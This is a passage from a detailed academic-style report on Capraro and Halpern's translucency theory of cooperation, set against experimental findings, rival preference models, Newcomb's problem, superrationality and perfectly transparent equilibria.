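The two corrections also affect a remark in both the 2014 and 2016 versions that cooperation in the traveler's dilemma and Bertrand competition does not require α to be above 0. Cooperation does require this if it means claiming or charging H, because an opaque traveler facing a bonus of at least 2 always prefers some lower claim, and an opaque firm always prefers some lower price. In the 2019 journal version, Capraro and Halpern again name both games among those in which translucency recovers regularities in people's behavior. With the corrected conditions, it recovers the regularities involving the bonus and the price floor, but the one involving the number of firms requires a further assumption about detection or the population.

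### Predictions the authors called untested

In 2014 and again in 2016, Capraro and Halpern named two predictions that, as far as they knew, nobody had tested in the laboratory. One is that people cooperate more in the traveler's dilemma when the difference between H and L is larger. This prediction still holds after the correction. With a bonus of 20 and β = 0.5, widening the range from 50 to 200 lowers the required α from 0.21 to 0.08. An opaque traveler would undercut at any range, but a translucent traveler whose deviation is noticed loses the chance of a payment near H and gets one near L, so a wider range increases the loss from detection.

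The other prediction, that cooperation in Bertrand competition increases with H when L and N are fixed and that the ratio L/H is what really matters, is only approximately right. Raising H makes charging L less attractive, but it also makes undercutting by one slightly more attractive, because one unit is a smaller part of the price. With two firms, the α required to deter undercutting rises from 0.44 at H = 10 to 0.495 at H = 100. If L = 2, a firm with α = 0.45 and β = 0.9 would cooperate at H = 10 but not at H = 100.

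An experimenter could avoid this complication by scaling the smallest permitted price cut with H. Keeping β constant would be harder. Charness and colleagues found that people expect more cooperation when it pays better, so a higher ceiling might raise cooperation by raising β, even if nobody thought others could detect a change of plan. A test of either prediction would therefore need to measure players' expectations of each other as well as their choices.

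## Whether people think and act as if translucent

In most experiments on social dilemmas, players choose once, at computers, without meeting or knowing who they are playing against. A player's choice can't leak to the others, so a player who understands the setup should have a detection probability α of 0. The theory predicts that she will then defect like an opaque player.

Capraro and Halpern admit that a belief in translucency is "arguably inappropriate" in the laboratory, but they think people bring it from daily life. David Rand and colleagues had argued that people learn strategies that work in everyday dealings and then use them by default in experiments. Capraro and Halpern suggest that the same is true of beliefs. Someone who is used to others noticing when she changes her plans may still expect this when she sits at a computer in the laboratory.

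Capraro and Halpern say that people assume some translucency partly to take the future into account, since a person who cheats a colleague today may suffer for it next week. This is plausible, but it confuses translucency with how cooperation works in repeated games, which doesn't require anyone to detect a change of plan before acting. If people cooperate with strangers out of a habit they formed in repeated dealings, the habit is enough to explain their cooperation without translucency.

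To tell whether a player fears detection or is following a habit, an experimenter has to change something that matters only to a player who fears detection. For example, she could tell the player that the other person has already chosen and can no longer respond. She could also let the players meet first, or ask them what they think would happen if they switched. Researchers have tried some of these things, mostly while studying other questions.

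### Learning what the other player did

Shafir and Tversky (1992), in *Thinking through uncertainty*, studied what people do in a prisoner's dilemma when they know the other player's choice and when they don't. Busemeyer, Asano and Lu (2025), in *Explaining interference effects in prisoner dilemma games*, review these results and those of a replication by Busemeyer and Matthews (2006). The table shows how many people cooperated.

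| | Not told | Told that the other cooperated | Told that the other defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shafir and Tversky** | 37% | 16% | 3% |
| **Busemeyer and Matthews** | 34% | 16% | 9% |

People cooperated more often when they didn't know the other player's choice than when they did. In 25% of cases in the original experiment, the same person defected after learning the other's choice, whether it was to cooperate or defect, but cooperated when she didn't know it. Psychologists call this the disjunction effect. It seems to violate Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, that if you would do something whether or not an event happened, you should also do it when you don't know if the event happened.

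Capraro and Halpern point out that translucency predicts this pattern, because a player no longer has to fear a response once she knows what the other has done. She also isn't being inconsistent, because the sure-thing principle assumes that her choice doesn't affect the event, and a translucent player thinks it might.

But translucency can't explain all the cooperation in the experiment. A selfish translucent player would defect in both of the conditions where she knows the other's choice, so the theory doesn't explain the difference between 16% and 3%. Some people presumably wanted to repay cooperation. Of the 37% who cooperated without knowing, 12 percentage points are people who also cooperated in at least one of the other conditions, so they must have had some other motive. The remaining 25 points are the most that translucency alone could explain.

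In *The disjunction effect does not violate the Law of Total Probability*, Gelastopoulos and Le Mens (2025) warn against inferring the effect from overall percentages. Suppose half of a population cooperates unless told that the other player cooperated, and the other half cooperates unless told that the other player defected. Then everyone cooperates when they don't know the other player's choice, and only 50% cooperate when told that the other player cooperated or when told that the other player defected, but nobody has violated the sure-thing principle.

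Gelastopoulos and Le Mens also derive a stricter test that does work with percentages. If everyone respects the principle, the cooperation rate among people who don't know the other player's choice can't be higher than the sum of the rates among people told that the other player cooperated and people told that the other player defected. In Shafir and Tversky's experiment, those two rates add up to 19%, but 37% of people who didn't know cooperated. Ignoring sampling error, at least 18% must therefore have violated the principle. In the replication, the two rates add up to 25%, so by the same reasoning at least 9% must have violated it.

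A more serious problem for translucency is that a similar effect appears when there is no other player. Tversky and Shafir asked people to imagine that they had just taken a bet with a 50% chance of winning $200 and a 50% chance of losing $100, and then asked whether they would take it again. Of 98 participants, 26 said they would take it again after a win and also after a loss, but not if they didn't know the result. Translucency can't explain this, because there was nobody to detect or respond to their choice. Later experiments have not always reproduced the effect, but where it does occur, whatever explains it might also explain behavior in the prisoner's dilemma.

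Shafir and Tversky's own explanation is that people don't think through each possibility when they are uncertain. A player who knows what the other did can easily see that defecting gives her a higher payoff. This is less obvious when she doesn't know, although it is true whatever the other did. She may also look at the payoff table as a whole and notice that mutual cooperation is better for both players than mutual defection.

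### Asking for a prediction

If people fail to think through the possibilities, asking them to predict the other player's choice might make them do so. *The disjunction effect and reason-based choice in games* (Croson, 1999) reports two experiments that tested this. In the first, 77.5% of people cooperated when they only had to choose, and 55% did when they had to make a prediction first. In the second, with different payoffs, the rate fell from 62.5% to 42.5%.

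Translucency doesn't predict this. Making a prediction doesn't affect the other player, who can respond just as before. The theory also assumes that the player already has a value of β, so stating it should make no difference. A defender of the theory would have to argue that thinking about the question lowers α or β.

There is some evidence that β does change. Busemeyer and colleagues report that Tesař found in 2020 that 65% of people cooperated when they chose before predicting, but only 42% did when they predicted first. Those who chose first were also more likely to predict cooperation (52%, compared with 39%). People who have just cooperated may want to believe that others will too. This supports the suspicion that the cooperators in Charness and colleagues' experiment guessed too high, because they stated their guesses after choosing.

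Asking players for a prediction can also increase cooperation. In an experiment by Blanco and colleagues, one player moved first and the other saw her move before responding. If the first player defected, both got 10. If she cooperated, she got 14 when the second player cooperated and 7 when he defected. Among first movers, 55% cooperated when asked for a prediction, compared with 28% when not asked. Those who were asked expected, on average, about 51% of second movers to cooperate. At that rate, a first player who cooperates would earn an average of about 10.6, slightly more than the 10 from defecting.

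In both experiments, making a prediction moved people toward the choice with the higher expected payoff for an opaque player. This fits the idea that some people hadn't worked out their payoffs, and suggests that some of the cooperation in one-shot games is due to inattention rather than fear of detection.

Busemeyer and colleagues prefer an explanation based on the mathematics of quantum theory. In ordinary probability theory, the chance that a player cooperates without knowing the other's choice is an average of her chances in the two possible cases. Quantum models add an "interference" term, which can push the result above or below that average. Gelastopoulos and Le Mens object that the disjunction effect doesn't require a quantum model, because telling someone what happened changes her situation, and ordinary probability theory doesn't require people to behave the same way in different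 situations. They note that their objection doesn't cover experiments like Croson's, where people guess the other's choice instead of learning it. But even if a quantum model fits the data, we can't learn from it whether players think others can detect their plans.

### When the other player has already chosen

In Shafir and Tversky's experiment, players who knew the other's choice also knew that it was too late for him to change it. Either fact could have caused them to defect. To tell which one did, an experimenter can tell a player that the other has already chosen without revealing the choice. If she cooperated because she doesn't think through the possibilities when uncertain, she should cooperate as often as before, since she still doesn't know his choice. If she cooperated because she feared detection, she should now defect, since he can no longer change his choice.

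In 1998, Michael Morris, Damien Sim and Vittorio Girotto found that people cooperated more when the other player had yet to choose than when he had already made a choice they didn't know. The researchers attributed this to an illusion of control, in which people feel that their own choice can influence one that hasn't been made yet.

This is better evidence for translucency than the disjunction effect, because it shows that people care whether the other player can still respond. But it doesn't show that they expect the other player to notice anything. A player may vaguely sense that cooperating will bring about cooperation, without knowing how. The theory would predict the same choice from her, but the explanation that guilty looks and other leaks give her away would be wrong.

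This vague sense resembles what Shafir and Tversky call quasi-magical thinking, in which people act as if their choice influenced the other player's, although they know that it doesn't. Capraro and Halpern suggest that translucency can be seen as a way to formalize this. Joanna Masel had already formalized it for the public goods game, and Daley and Sadowski (2017) did so for symmetric games with two players and two actions. Translucency applies to many more games, which Capraro and Halpern see as an advantage.

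Yet the two ideas differ in what they require a player to believe. A translucent player believes that her switch might cause a response, so she should stop cooperating once a response is impossible. A quasi-magical thinker may still cooperate then. In a 1984 experiment by George Quattrone and Amos Tversky, people taking a medical test chose actions that would lead to a favourable diagnosis, such as a strong heart, although the actions obviously couldn't affect their health. Their heart condition was already fixed, like a choice that another player has already made. The drop in cooperation in the "already chosen" condition is therefore evidence for translucency, and the cooperation that remains is evidence for quasi-magical thinking.

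### Similar players

The psychologist Ilan Fischer has proposed another reason why a player might expect the other's choice to match her own. In his theory, each player estimates how similar the other is to her, and Fischer treats this similarity as the probability p that they will make the same choice. The other player then cooperates with probability p if she cooperates and 1 − p if she defects.

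With the payoffs b and c, cooperating is better if (2p − 1)b ≥ c, which is very close to the condition for translucent players. In both theories, a player cooperates if she thinks that doing so raises the probability of the other's cooperation by at least c/b. That increase is αβ in Capraro and Halpern's theory and 2p − 1 in Fischer's. If b is five times c, αβ must be at least 0.2 in the first theory, and p at least 0.6 in the second.

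In one experiment on Fischer's theory, 215 undergraduates played one of two prisoner's dilemmas after the experimenters led them to see the other player as either more similar or less similar to themselves. In the game where the theory predicts cooperation only if p is above 0.63, 59% cooperated under high similarity and 33% under low similarity. In the game where p must be above 0.8, the rates were 34% and 25%.

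Fischer's theory explains the result more directly, because making the other player seem similar doesn't make him better able to detect a change of plan. But the result is also consistent with translucency. A cooperator who thinks the other player is like her may expect him to cooperate too, which raises β and so makes cooperation easier to justify. To separate the theories, an experimenter could again tell players that the other player has already chosen. This doesn't change how similar he is, so Fischer's theory predicts that they will cooperate as much as before.

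### What other people can detect

The timing experiments concern what players believe. Testing whether people really are translucent requires players who meet. In an experiment that Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan published in 1993, people talked in groups of three, then each privately played a prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two and predicted what each would do.

Overall, players defected 26% of the time. Those predicted to defect did so 57% of the time, and those predicted to cooperate did so 81% of the time. The predictions were better than chance but far from perfect. John Sparks, Tyler Burleigh and Pat Barclay likewise reported in 2016 that people could predict each other's choices with some accuracy after meeting face to face, when they knew before meeting that they would play.

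The figures of Frank and his colleagues imply that about 40% of defectors aroused suspicion, compared with 11% of cooperators. Defecting therefore raised the chance of suspicion by about 29 percentage points, which is a rough measure of how translucent these players were. If everyone who suspected a defector defected in response, but would otherwise have cooperated at the average rate of 74%, then defecting would lower the other player's chance of cooperating by about 21 points. A selfish player would then have reason to cooperate if b was at least about 4.7 times c.

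However, players could predict a defection without detecting a change of plan, and these experiments don't distinguish players who switched from those who never intended to cooperate. The players also talked to each other, so some of the information probably came from what they said and how friendly they were.

People also tend to think they are easier to read than they are. Capraro and Halpern cite work by Gilovich and colleagues showing that liars overestimate how easily others can detect their lies, and that people think their disgust is more visible than it is. A player's believed α may therefore be well above the true one. If so, people who meet could cooperate partly because they overestimate α, and would have less reason to cooperate if they learned how little others notice.

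These findings make it reasonable to suppose that α is above 0 when people are face to face. They are much weaker evidence about anonymous games, because a liar who overestimates how much her face reveals is being watched, while a player at a computer would have to feel visible to someone in another room.

### Pictures of eyes

Capraro and Halpern also cite several studies in which people who saw images of watching eyes gave more in public goods games or littered less. They suggest that the images make people feel more translucent, and that experimenters might be able to use something similar to change α.

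If a picture can have this effect, people might well feel observed in an anonymous laboratory. But the evidence for the effect has weakened since 2016. In 2017, Stefanie Northover and colleagues published two meta-analyses, one of how much people gave and one of whether they gave anything. Neither found evidence that artificial signs of surveillance increase generosity. A later meta-analysis by Keith Dear, Kevin Dutton and Elaine Fox found that such signs reduce antisocial behaviour like littering. The results on generosity are more relevant to social dilemmas, because cooperating in them means giving something up.

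Even a reliable effect would be hard to interpret. Someone who drops litter has no opponent who might drop litter in return, but she may worry about her reputation, which plays no part in the αβb ≥ c condition.

### Preferences and noisy choices

Many economists explain cooperation by changing their assumptions about what players want, but not about what players believe would happen if they deviated. Capraro and Halpern compare translucency with several theories of this kind and with one in which players make mistakes.

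In Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's model of inequity aversion, people dislike being ahead of others, but less than they dislike being behind. In the public goods game, a player who keeps her dollar while the others contribute gains 1 − ρ but ends up a dollar ahead of them. She contributes if her dislike of being a dollar ahead is at least as large as that gain, so the threshold is 1 − ρ. Capraro and Halpern give it as (1 − ρ)/ρ because they multiply the difference in payoffs by ρ. The difference is the whole dollar, since everyone gets the same amount from the pool. With ρ = 0.5, the correct threshold is 0.5 and theirs is 1.

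The mistake doesn't affect their main point that neither threshold depends on the number of players. Inequity aversion therefore gives no reason for larger groups to cooperate more when ρ stays the same. That counts against the model only if larger groups do cooperate more, and the evidence for that is mixed.

Quantal response equilibrium, a theory by Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey, assumes that players are more likely to choose options with higher expected payoffs but sometimes choose worse ones. Since defection always pays more in the prisoner's dilemma, the theory predicts that people will cooperate less than half the time. But Capraro and Halpern note that cooperation reached almost 80% in the experiment where b was ten times c. The theory also wrongly predicts that raising b while c stayed at ten cents would have no effect in that experiment, because defecting always pays exactly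 c more than cooperating, whatever b is.

### A preference that looks like translucency

Capraro and Halpern found only one other theory that predicts all the regularities they wanted to explain. Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin assume that people care about their own payoff, the total payoff of all players, and the payoff of whoever is worst off. A player's utility is

(1 − s) × own payoff + s × [m × lowest payoff + (1 − m) × total payoff],

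where s is the weight she gives to social concerns and m is the share of that weight that goes to the worst-off player.

To see why this model matches translucency so well, suppose first that m = 0, so she cares only about her own payoff and the total. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating costs her c and raises the total by b − c. She cooperates if −(1 − s)c + s(b − c) ≥ 0, which simplifies to

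sb ≥ c.

In the public goods game, contributing costs her 1 − ρ and raises the total by ρN − 1. She contributes if

sρ(N − 1) ≥ 1 − ρ.

These are the conditions for a translucent player, with s in place of αβ. A selfish player who thinks αβ = 0.2 and an opaque player with s = 0.2 will make the same choice as each other in both games, whatever the payoffs and the size of the group. Changing b, c, ρ or N therefore can't show which theory is right. The experiments in the previous section that are consistent with translucency support Charness and Rabin's model equally well.

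In Bertrand competition, Charness and Rabin's model does better. Now suppose that m = 1, so a firm's social concern is only for the worst-off. If all its competitors charge H, a firm that undercuts them by one gains H − 1 − H/N and reduces the lowest payoff from H/N to 0. It resists if

(1 − s)(H − 1) ≤ H/N.

With H = 100, s must be at least 0.495 for two firms and 0.75 for four. Undercutting is therefore harder to resist when there are more firms, which matches the experiments. Capraro and Halpern's model gives the same condition only if all competitors notice a price cut or none do, but they assume that each competitor notices it independently.

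The disjunction effect, which Capraro and Halpern discuss, distinguishes the two theories. In the same paper, they say that it seems difficult to do this with social dilemmas alone. Charness and Rabin's players care only about final payoffs, as do inequity-averse players. If such a player prefers to defect both when she knows that the other player cooperated and when she knows that he defected, she must also prefer to defect when she doesn't know what he did. So neither Charness and Rabin's theory nor inequity aversion can explain why some people defected in both cases but cooperated when they were uncertain.

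The table compares what each theory predicts in the two situations that best distinguish them, assuming that telling a player the other has already chosen doesn't change what she expects his choice to be.

| Theory | Can a player defect on learning either choice but cooperate when uncertain? | Does cooperation fall if the other has already chosen in secret? |
|---|---|---|
| **Translucency** | Yes | Yes |
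| **Inequity aversion** | No | No |
| **Charness and Rabin** | No | No |
| **Quantal response** | Only by chance | No |
| **Quasi-magical thinking** | Yes | Not necessarily |
| **Perceived similarity** | Yes | No |

Translucency is the only theory in the table that clearly predicts both results. This is the best experimental evidence for translucency, but it depends heavily on the timing effect and doesn't cover Croson's finding that predictions reduce cooperation. Different theories can also be true of different people, or of the same person to different degrees. Capraro and Halpern think several factors probably contribute to cooperation.

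### Giving the money away

Capraro and Halpern use a variant of the dictator game, in which only one player makes a choice, to separate their theory from Charness and Rabin's. That player can either gain x while the other loses x, or lose x while the other gains x. Both options give a total of 0 and a lowest payoff of −x, so Charness and Rabin's social concerns don't favour either. Charness and Rabin's model therefore predicts that she will choose to gain x, unless she gives no weight to her own payoff, in which case she is indifferent.

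In the 2014 version of their paper, Capraro and Halpern report that 25% of people gave the money away in an experiment by Capraro. The 2016 version reports that one in six people strictly preferred to give it away, and calls them "hyper-altruistic". Either result is a problem for Charness and Rabin's model if these people's choices reflected what they wanted.

The result less clearly supports translucency. The other player has no choice to make, so he can't respond by defecting, and α plays no role. Capraro and Halpern instead rely on the player's concern for what her friends and neighbours would think. For each real player, they add another player who represents her social network and either observes what she did or doesn't. She may give the money away if she expects her network to approve and there is some chance that it will find out.

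The theory doesn't determine how large the payoff for approval is or what people approve of. With a large enough payoff, the model could explain almost any choice. With the same payoff added, Charness and Rabin's model would explain the result too.

There are also simpler explanations. A person who cares more about the other player's money than her own would give hers away even if she were sure nobody would ever know. Capraro and Halpern cite an experiment by Molly Crockett and colleagues whose title states that harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decisions, which is relevant because keeping the money in this game makes someone else lose x. Some people may also have chosen carelessly. A theory of noisy choice allows people to choose the worse of two options at any rate below 50%, so a rate of 25% is consistent with it.

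In another experiment, people could either give a dollar to an anonymous stranger or burn it, and more than 90% gave it away. Capraro and Halpern cite this as evidence against Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels's model of inequity aversion, which predicts that people would burn the dollar to keep things equal. But a translucent player who cares only about their own money would be indifferent, so here too the theory can explain the result only by adding social approval. Charness and Rabin's model explains it without any addition, because giving the dollar away raises the total payoff.

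Capraro and Halpern developed the extension further in the 2019 journal version, where the observer can be a player's social group or God. An experiment could test it by varying whether anyone will learn what the player did while keeping the payoffs the same. If people give the money away just as often when even the experimenter can't find out, fear of being observed is a poor explanation, unless they think God is watching.

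### Measuring α

All this evidence is indirect, because none of the experiments measured α. Capraro and Halpern wrote in both 2014 and 2016 that it would be important to find out whether people believe they are translucent and, if so, how large α is. There may still be no published experiment that does this.

One reason could be that α is hard to measure. Experimenters often pay people for accurate guesses, as Charness and colleagues did when they asked about cooperation rates. They can do this for β because they can count how many people cooperated. To measure α, they would have to ask a cooperator what she believes would have happened if she had defected, and they can't pay her for accuracy because they can't check her answer.

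An experimenter could get around this by having a computer occasionally reverse a player's choice and paying her for correctly guessing what the other player did in those cases. But the player hasn't changed her mind when a computer switches her choice, so even if she thinks her guilt would show, she has no reason to feel guilty about the switch. The experimenter would therefore be paying for the answer to a slightly different question from the one in the theory.

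It may be easier to change α than to measure it. Suppose pairs of strangers play a prisoner's dilemma over a live video link. The experimenter varies whether the players can see each other while they decide, and whether both can still change their choices or the other player's choice is already final. A player who fears detection should cooperate most when the other can both see her and respond. Seeing a face may also make people kinder, but that should happen whether or not the other's choice is final. If seeing each other raises cooperation more when the other player can still respond, the difference would be hard to explain by kindness or habit alone.

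## Newcomb's problem and correlated choices

Some people in experiments cooperate even when they know that the other player has already chosen. They may see their own choice as a sign of what the other player chose. Fear of a leak can't explain their cooperation, because they know the other player can no longer respond. Since 1969, when Robert Nozick published a puzzle by the physicist William Newcomb, philosophers have argued about whether such signs are reasons to act.

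In Newcomb's problem, a chooser faces two boxes. A clear box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor with a good record has already guessed what she will do. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected her to one-box, and otherwise left that box empty.

| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
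|---|---|---|
| **One-boxing** | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| **Two-boxing** | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

Two-boxing strictly dominates one-boxing, since it pays $1,000 more in each column. But if the predictor is right 90% of the time, people who one-box get $900,000 on average, and people who two-box get $101,000.

The chooser's payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma with b = 1,000,000 and c = 1,000, with 1,000 added to each payoff. David Lewis argued in 1979 that the prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem, in which each prisoner can treat her own choice as evidence of what the other will do.

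### Causes and evidence

Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news. It gives each possible state s the probability that s has if one performs the act a:

V(a) = Σ P(s | a) × u(a, s)

Causal decision theory counts only what an act would bring about. It describes the situation by states that the act cannot influence, and gives them the same probabilities whatever one does:

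U(a) = Σ P(s) × u(a, s)

The predictor has already filled the opaque box or left it empty, so the causal theorist uses the same probability p of a full box whether she takes one box or both. She expects p × $1,000,000 from one-boxing and $1,000 more from two-boxing, so she takes both boxes whatever p is.

The probability that an evidential theorist assigns to a full box depends on her choice. If the predictor is right with probability q, she expects q × 1,000,000 from one-boxing and (1 − q) × 1,000,000 + 1,000 from two-boxing. One-boxing is at least as good if (2q − 1) × 1,000,000 ≥ 1,000, that is, if q is at least 0.5005, which is only slightly better than a coin toss.

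### The predictor in terms of α and β

The following calculation is this report's extension of Capraro and Halpern's model to Newcomb's problem, which is not one of their four games.

Suppose the chooser intends to one-box and thinks the opaque box is full with probability β. She also thinks that if she switched to two-boxing, there is a probability α that the predictor would have foreseen this and left an otherwise full box empty. She then expects β × 1,000,000 from one-boxing and (1 − α)β × 1,000,000 + 1,000 from two-boxing. One-boxing is translucently rational if

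αβ × 1,000,000 ≥ 1,000,

which is the condition αβb ≥ c from the prisoner's dilemma.

If the predictor is right with probability q about both choices, the box is full with probability q when she one-boxes and 1 − q when she two-boxes. So β = q and (1 − α)β = 1 − q. Subtracting one from the other gives

αβ = 2q − 1,

and the threshold is again q = 0.5005. A predictor who is right 90% of the time corresponds to β = 0.9 and α of about 0.89. Ilan Fischer's theory of similar players contains the same expression, with the probability that two players choose alike in place of q.

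A translucent chooser with these beliefs therefore makes the same choice as an evidential theorist. But α has a different meaning here than it did for the two firms, where it was the chance that news of a decision would reach someone who could still act on it.

### What a causal theorist accepts

A causal decision theorist can choose not to sue in the lawsuit game. A leak would cause firm 2 to sue back, and firm 1's act can't affect whether its boardroom is leaky, so the causal formula gives the same result as the original calculation. Cooperation between translucent players therefore doesn't require evidential decision theory.

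Now suppose both boardrooms are soundproof, but the directors of both firms trained at the same business school, and pairs of firms like this have made the same choice 90% of the time. An evidential theorist on firm 1's board expects 0.1 × (−20) = −2 from holding back and 0.9 × (−19) + 0.1 × 1 = −17 from suing, so she votes to hold back. A causal theorist on the same board votes to sue, because nothing firm 1 does can affect firm 2.

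Newcomb's problem is like the case with soundproof boardrooms. The predictor may have studied the chooser closely, but it finished before she chose, so changing her mind now can't alter what is in the opaque box. The causal theorist will therefore insist that the closest-state function f, which gives the state that would result from a switch, respects unilateral deviations. If she switches, the box stays as it was. So α is 0 and she takes both boxes, even when she is 99% sure that the opaque box is full.

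Her opponent may reply that if she were to take both boxes, the predictor would have foreseen it, and the box would be empty. Philosophers call this a backtracking counterfactual, because a change in the present implies a difference in the past. Someone who accepts it will let f change the contents of the box. An evidential theorist also recommends taking only one box, but without using counterfactuals, because taking both is evidence that the box is empty.

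The table shows the two versions of f for a chooser who trusts the predictor completely. If she intends to one-box, she is certain that the box is full, and if she intends to two-box, she is certain that it is empty.

| If she switches, the contents | Switching from one-boxing | Switching from two-boxing | Rational choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **stay the same** | gains 1,000 | loses 1,000 | Two-boxing |
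| **match the new choice** | loses 999,000 | gains 999,000 | One-boxing |

The chooser's beliefs about the predictor are the same in both rows, so the predictor's accuracy does not determine f. Both versions meet the two conditions that Halpern and Pass place on f, so the formalism can represent either side of the dispute but cannot settle it. Halpern and Pass draw on Lewis's work on counterfactuals. Lewis thought that we ordinarily hold the past fixed when we consider what would happen if we acted differently, but Halpern and Pass's definition does not include this restriction.

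Suppose the predictor is a player who earns 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. No strategy is then minimax dominated, so common counterfactual belief of rationality (CCBR) permits both one-boxing and two-boxing. If f must respect unilateral deviations, CCBR permits only two-boxing with an empty box.

David Wolpert and Gregory Benford reached a similar conclusion in 2013 with a different argument. According to Fourny, they showed that one-boxers and two-boxers use incompatible models of how the choice and the prediction depend on each other, and that each side reasons correctly within its own model.

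### Superrational players

Douglas Hofstadter introduced superrationality in a 1983 column in *Scientific American* and challenged colleagues to a 20-player prisoner's dilemma. One of them, Martin Gardner, had written about Newcomb's problem in the same magazine. He saw that the dilemma resembled it but still defected, with some regret.

Hofstadter argued that superrational players will choose alike because, if reasoning alone determines the right choice, all ideal reasoners in the same situation will make it. They therefore cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, but no player causes another to cooperate, just as two people who add up the same column of figures don't cause each other's answers.

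A causal theorist can accept that the players' answers will match and still object that each player would gain by defecting, given what the others do. Superrational players therefore need something like the second row of the table, where if one player switches, the others do too.

Fourny's theorem that CCBR subsumes superrationality has two parts. One is that superrational outcomes are individually rational, which follows from the argument given earlier. The other is that a superrational strategy σ survives the deletion of minimax dominated strategies. For any other strategy v in a two-player game,

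max u(σ, t) ≥ u(σ, σ) ≥ u(v, v) ≥ min u(v, t),

where t ranges over the other player's strategies. The middle step holds because σ pays the most when everyone chooses alike, and the outer steps follow from the definitions of maximum and minimum. The worst payoff from v is therefore never above the best payoff from σ, so v cannot minimax dominate σ.

This shows that σ survives the first round. The order of deletion doesn't matter, so Fourny removes each dominated strategy for all players at once, which keeps the game symmetric. Among the remaining strategies, σ still gives the highest payoff when everyone chooses the same one, so it survives every later round by the same argument. The argument holds for any number of players.

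The theorem concerns which outcomes are possible, and translucent and superrational players may have quite different reasons for the same outcome. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other:

| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **Straight** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

In Chicken, superrational drivers both swerve. A translucent driver swerves only if she fears that, if she went straight, the other driver would too. But if he noticed her switch, he would do better to keep swerving, since that gives him 1 instead of 0. Detection would therefore help her, so the chance that her intention leaks is a reason to go straight. CCBR still permits both drivers to swerve, because a driver may fear that if she went straight, the other would mistakenly believe she was swerving and go straight too.

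Fourny's theorem also does not cover randomized choices, which Hofstadter sometimes needed. In his platonia dilemma, one of 20 people can win a billion dollars by being the only one to send a telegram. If everyone does the same thing without randomizing, either 20 telegrams arrive or none do, and nobody wins. Superrational players instead each send a telegram with probability 1/20, which gives about a 38% chance that exactly one arrives.

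### Perfect prediction

Superrationality applies only to symmetric games. *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy, 2014) extends one-boxing to games in which players move in turn. Suppose player 1 can stop, leaving both players with 0, or pass the move to player 2. Player 2 can then share, giving each player 1, or take 2 and leave player 1 with −1. In standard theory, player 2 would take 2, so player 1 stops.

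If player 1 predicts perfectly, player 2 can reason differently. If she were going to take the 2, player 1 would have foreseen it and stopped, so she would have no move. She does have a move, so she shares. This is backtracking reasoning, because it supposes that a different choice now would mean a different decision by player 1 earlier, even though that decision is already fixed, like the contents of Newcomb's box.

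Fourny's perfectly transparent equilibrium carries the idea over to games in which players choose at the same time. Each choice is still perfectly predicted, but the prediction happens in another room and not in the past. The procedure is the one described earlier, which repeatedly deletes every profile that isn't individually rational. Let S₀ be the set of all profiles. The set Sₖ contains the profiles that give every player i at least

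maxₐ minₜ uᵢ(a, t),

where a and t range only over combinations in Sₖ₋₁. If one profile belongs to every Sₖ, it is the equilibrium. No other outcome is better for all players. The definition assumes that no player is indifferent between any two profiles.

Eliminating outcomes this way leaves only mutual restraint in the lawsuit game, but it leaves no outcome in chicken. Each driver can guarantee at least 1 by swerving, so the crash is eliminated first. With the crash ruled out, a driver who goes straight is sure of 3. Any remaining outcome must then give both drivers at least 3, and none does. Superrationality still gives an answer in chicken, so it agrees with perfectly transparent equilibrium only in the symmetric games where such an equilibrium exists.

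In *Kripke Semantics of the Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium*, Fourny (2018) sets out what players must know and believe to reach this outcome. He uses Saul Kripke's method of explaining knowledge and necessity through possible worlds. His worlds resemble Halpern and Pass's states, and he keeps a closest-state function that allows the other players to respond, but he makes several changes to their model.

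Fourny's players predict each other perfectly, so his model needs no probabilities. They must also be rational after any switch they make, which raises a problem with switches that could never be rational, such as giving money to a stranger. Fourny solves this by adding logically impossible worlds. If a switch leads to one, the player regards the switch as impossible and ignores it when deciding what is rational.

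Fourny arranges the worlds in levels to determine which switches are possible. Each switch leads one level down. At level 1, players treat every switch as possible, and at higher levels they can rule out more of them. He proves that the profiles in Sₖ are exactly those that can occur at level k.

When both firms hold back in the lawsuit game, firm 1's reason is different at levels 2 and 3. At level 2, it believes that suing would lead to mutual lawsuits. At level 3, it has worked out that mutual lawsuits can't happen either, so it sees no possible outcome that involves suing.

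Fourny himself calls the assumption that players know everyone's strategies in all possible worlds "outrageously unrealistic", but adds that players only need to believe that they predict perfectly. The players also can't be perfect logicians at every level, because their reasoning has to become weaker at each lower one. He conjectures that no useful model can combine complete factual knowledge, complete logical knowledge and rationality in every possible world.

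Fourny places CCBR on a spectrum between opaque players and fully transparent ones, with his own equilibrium at the transparent end. But making players gradually more transparent doesn't always lead to his equilibrium, because CCBR and his equilibrium sometimes select different outcomes. He attributes this discontinuity to the worlds that his players can prove impossible.

### Dependency equilibria

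Wolfgang Spohn's approach allows for imperfect correlation and doesn't need impossible worlds. Halpern and Pass describe it as perhaps the closest to their own. Spohn (2007), in *Dependency Equilibria*, starts with a single probability distribution p over all combinations of the players' actions. Each player's belief about the others is conditional on what she does herself. The distribution is a dependency equilibrium if, for every action a that a player might take and every alternative a′,

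Σ p(t | a) × u(a, t) ≥ Σ p(t | a′) × u(a′, t),

where t ranges over the others' actions. This is the evidential formula, applied to all the players at once.

Correlated equilibria also allow players' actions to depend on each other. But when a player in a correlated equilibrium considers a different action, she keeps the belief about the other players that she formed on receiving her signal, so defection still looks better. In a dependency equilibrium, she evaluates each action using her belief about what the others will do if she takes it.

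Spohn's prisoner's dilemma gives each player 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator 0. The following probabilities form a dependency equilibrium:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| **Ann defects** | 1/8 | 3/8 |

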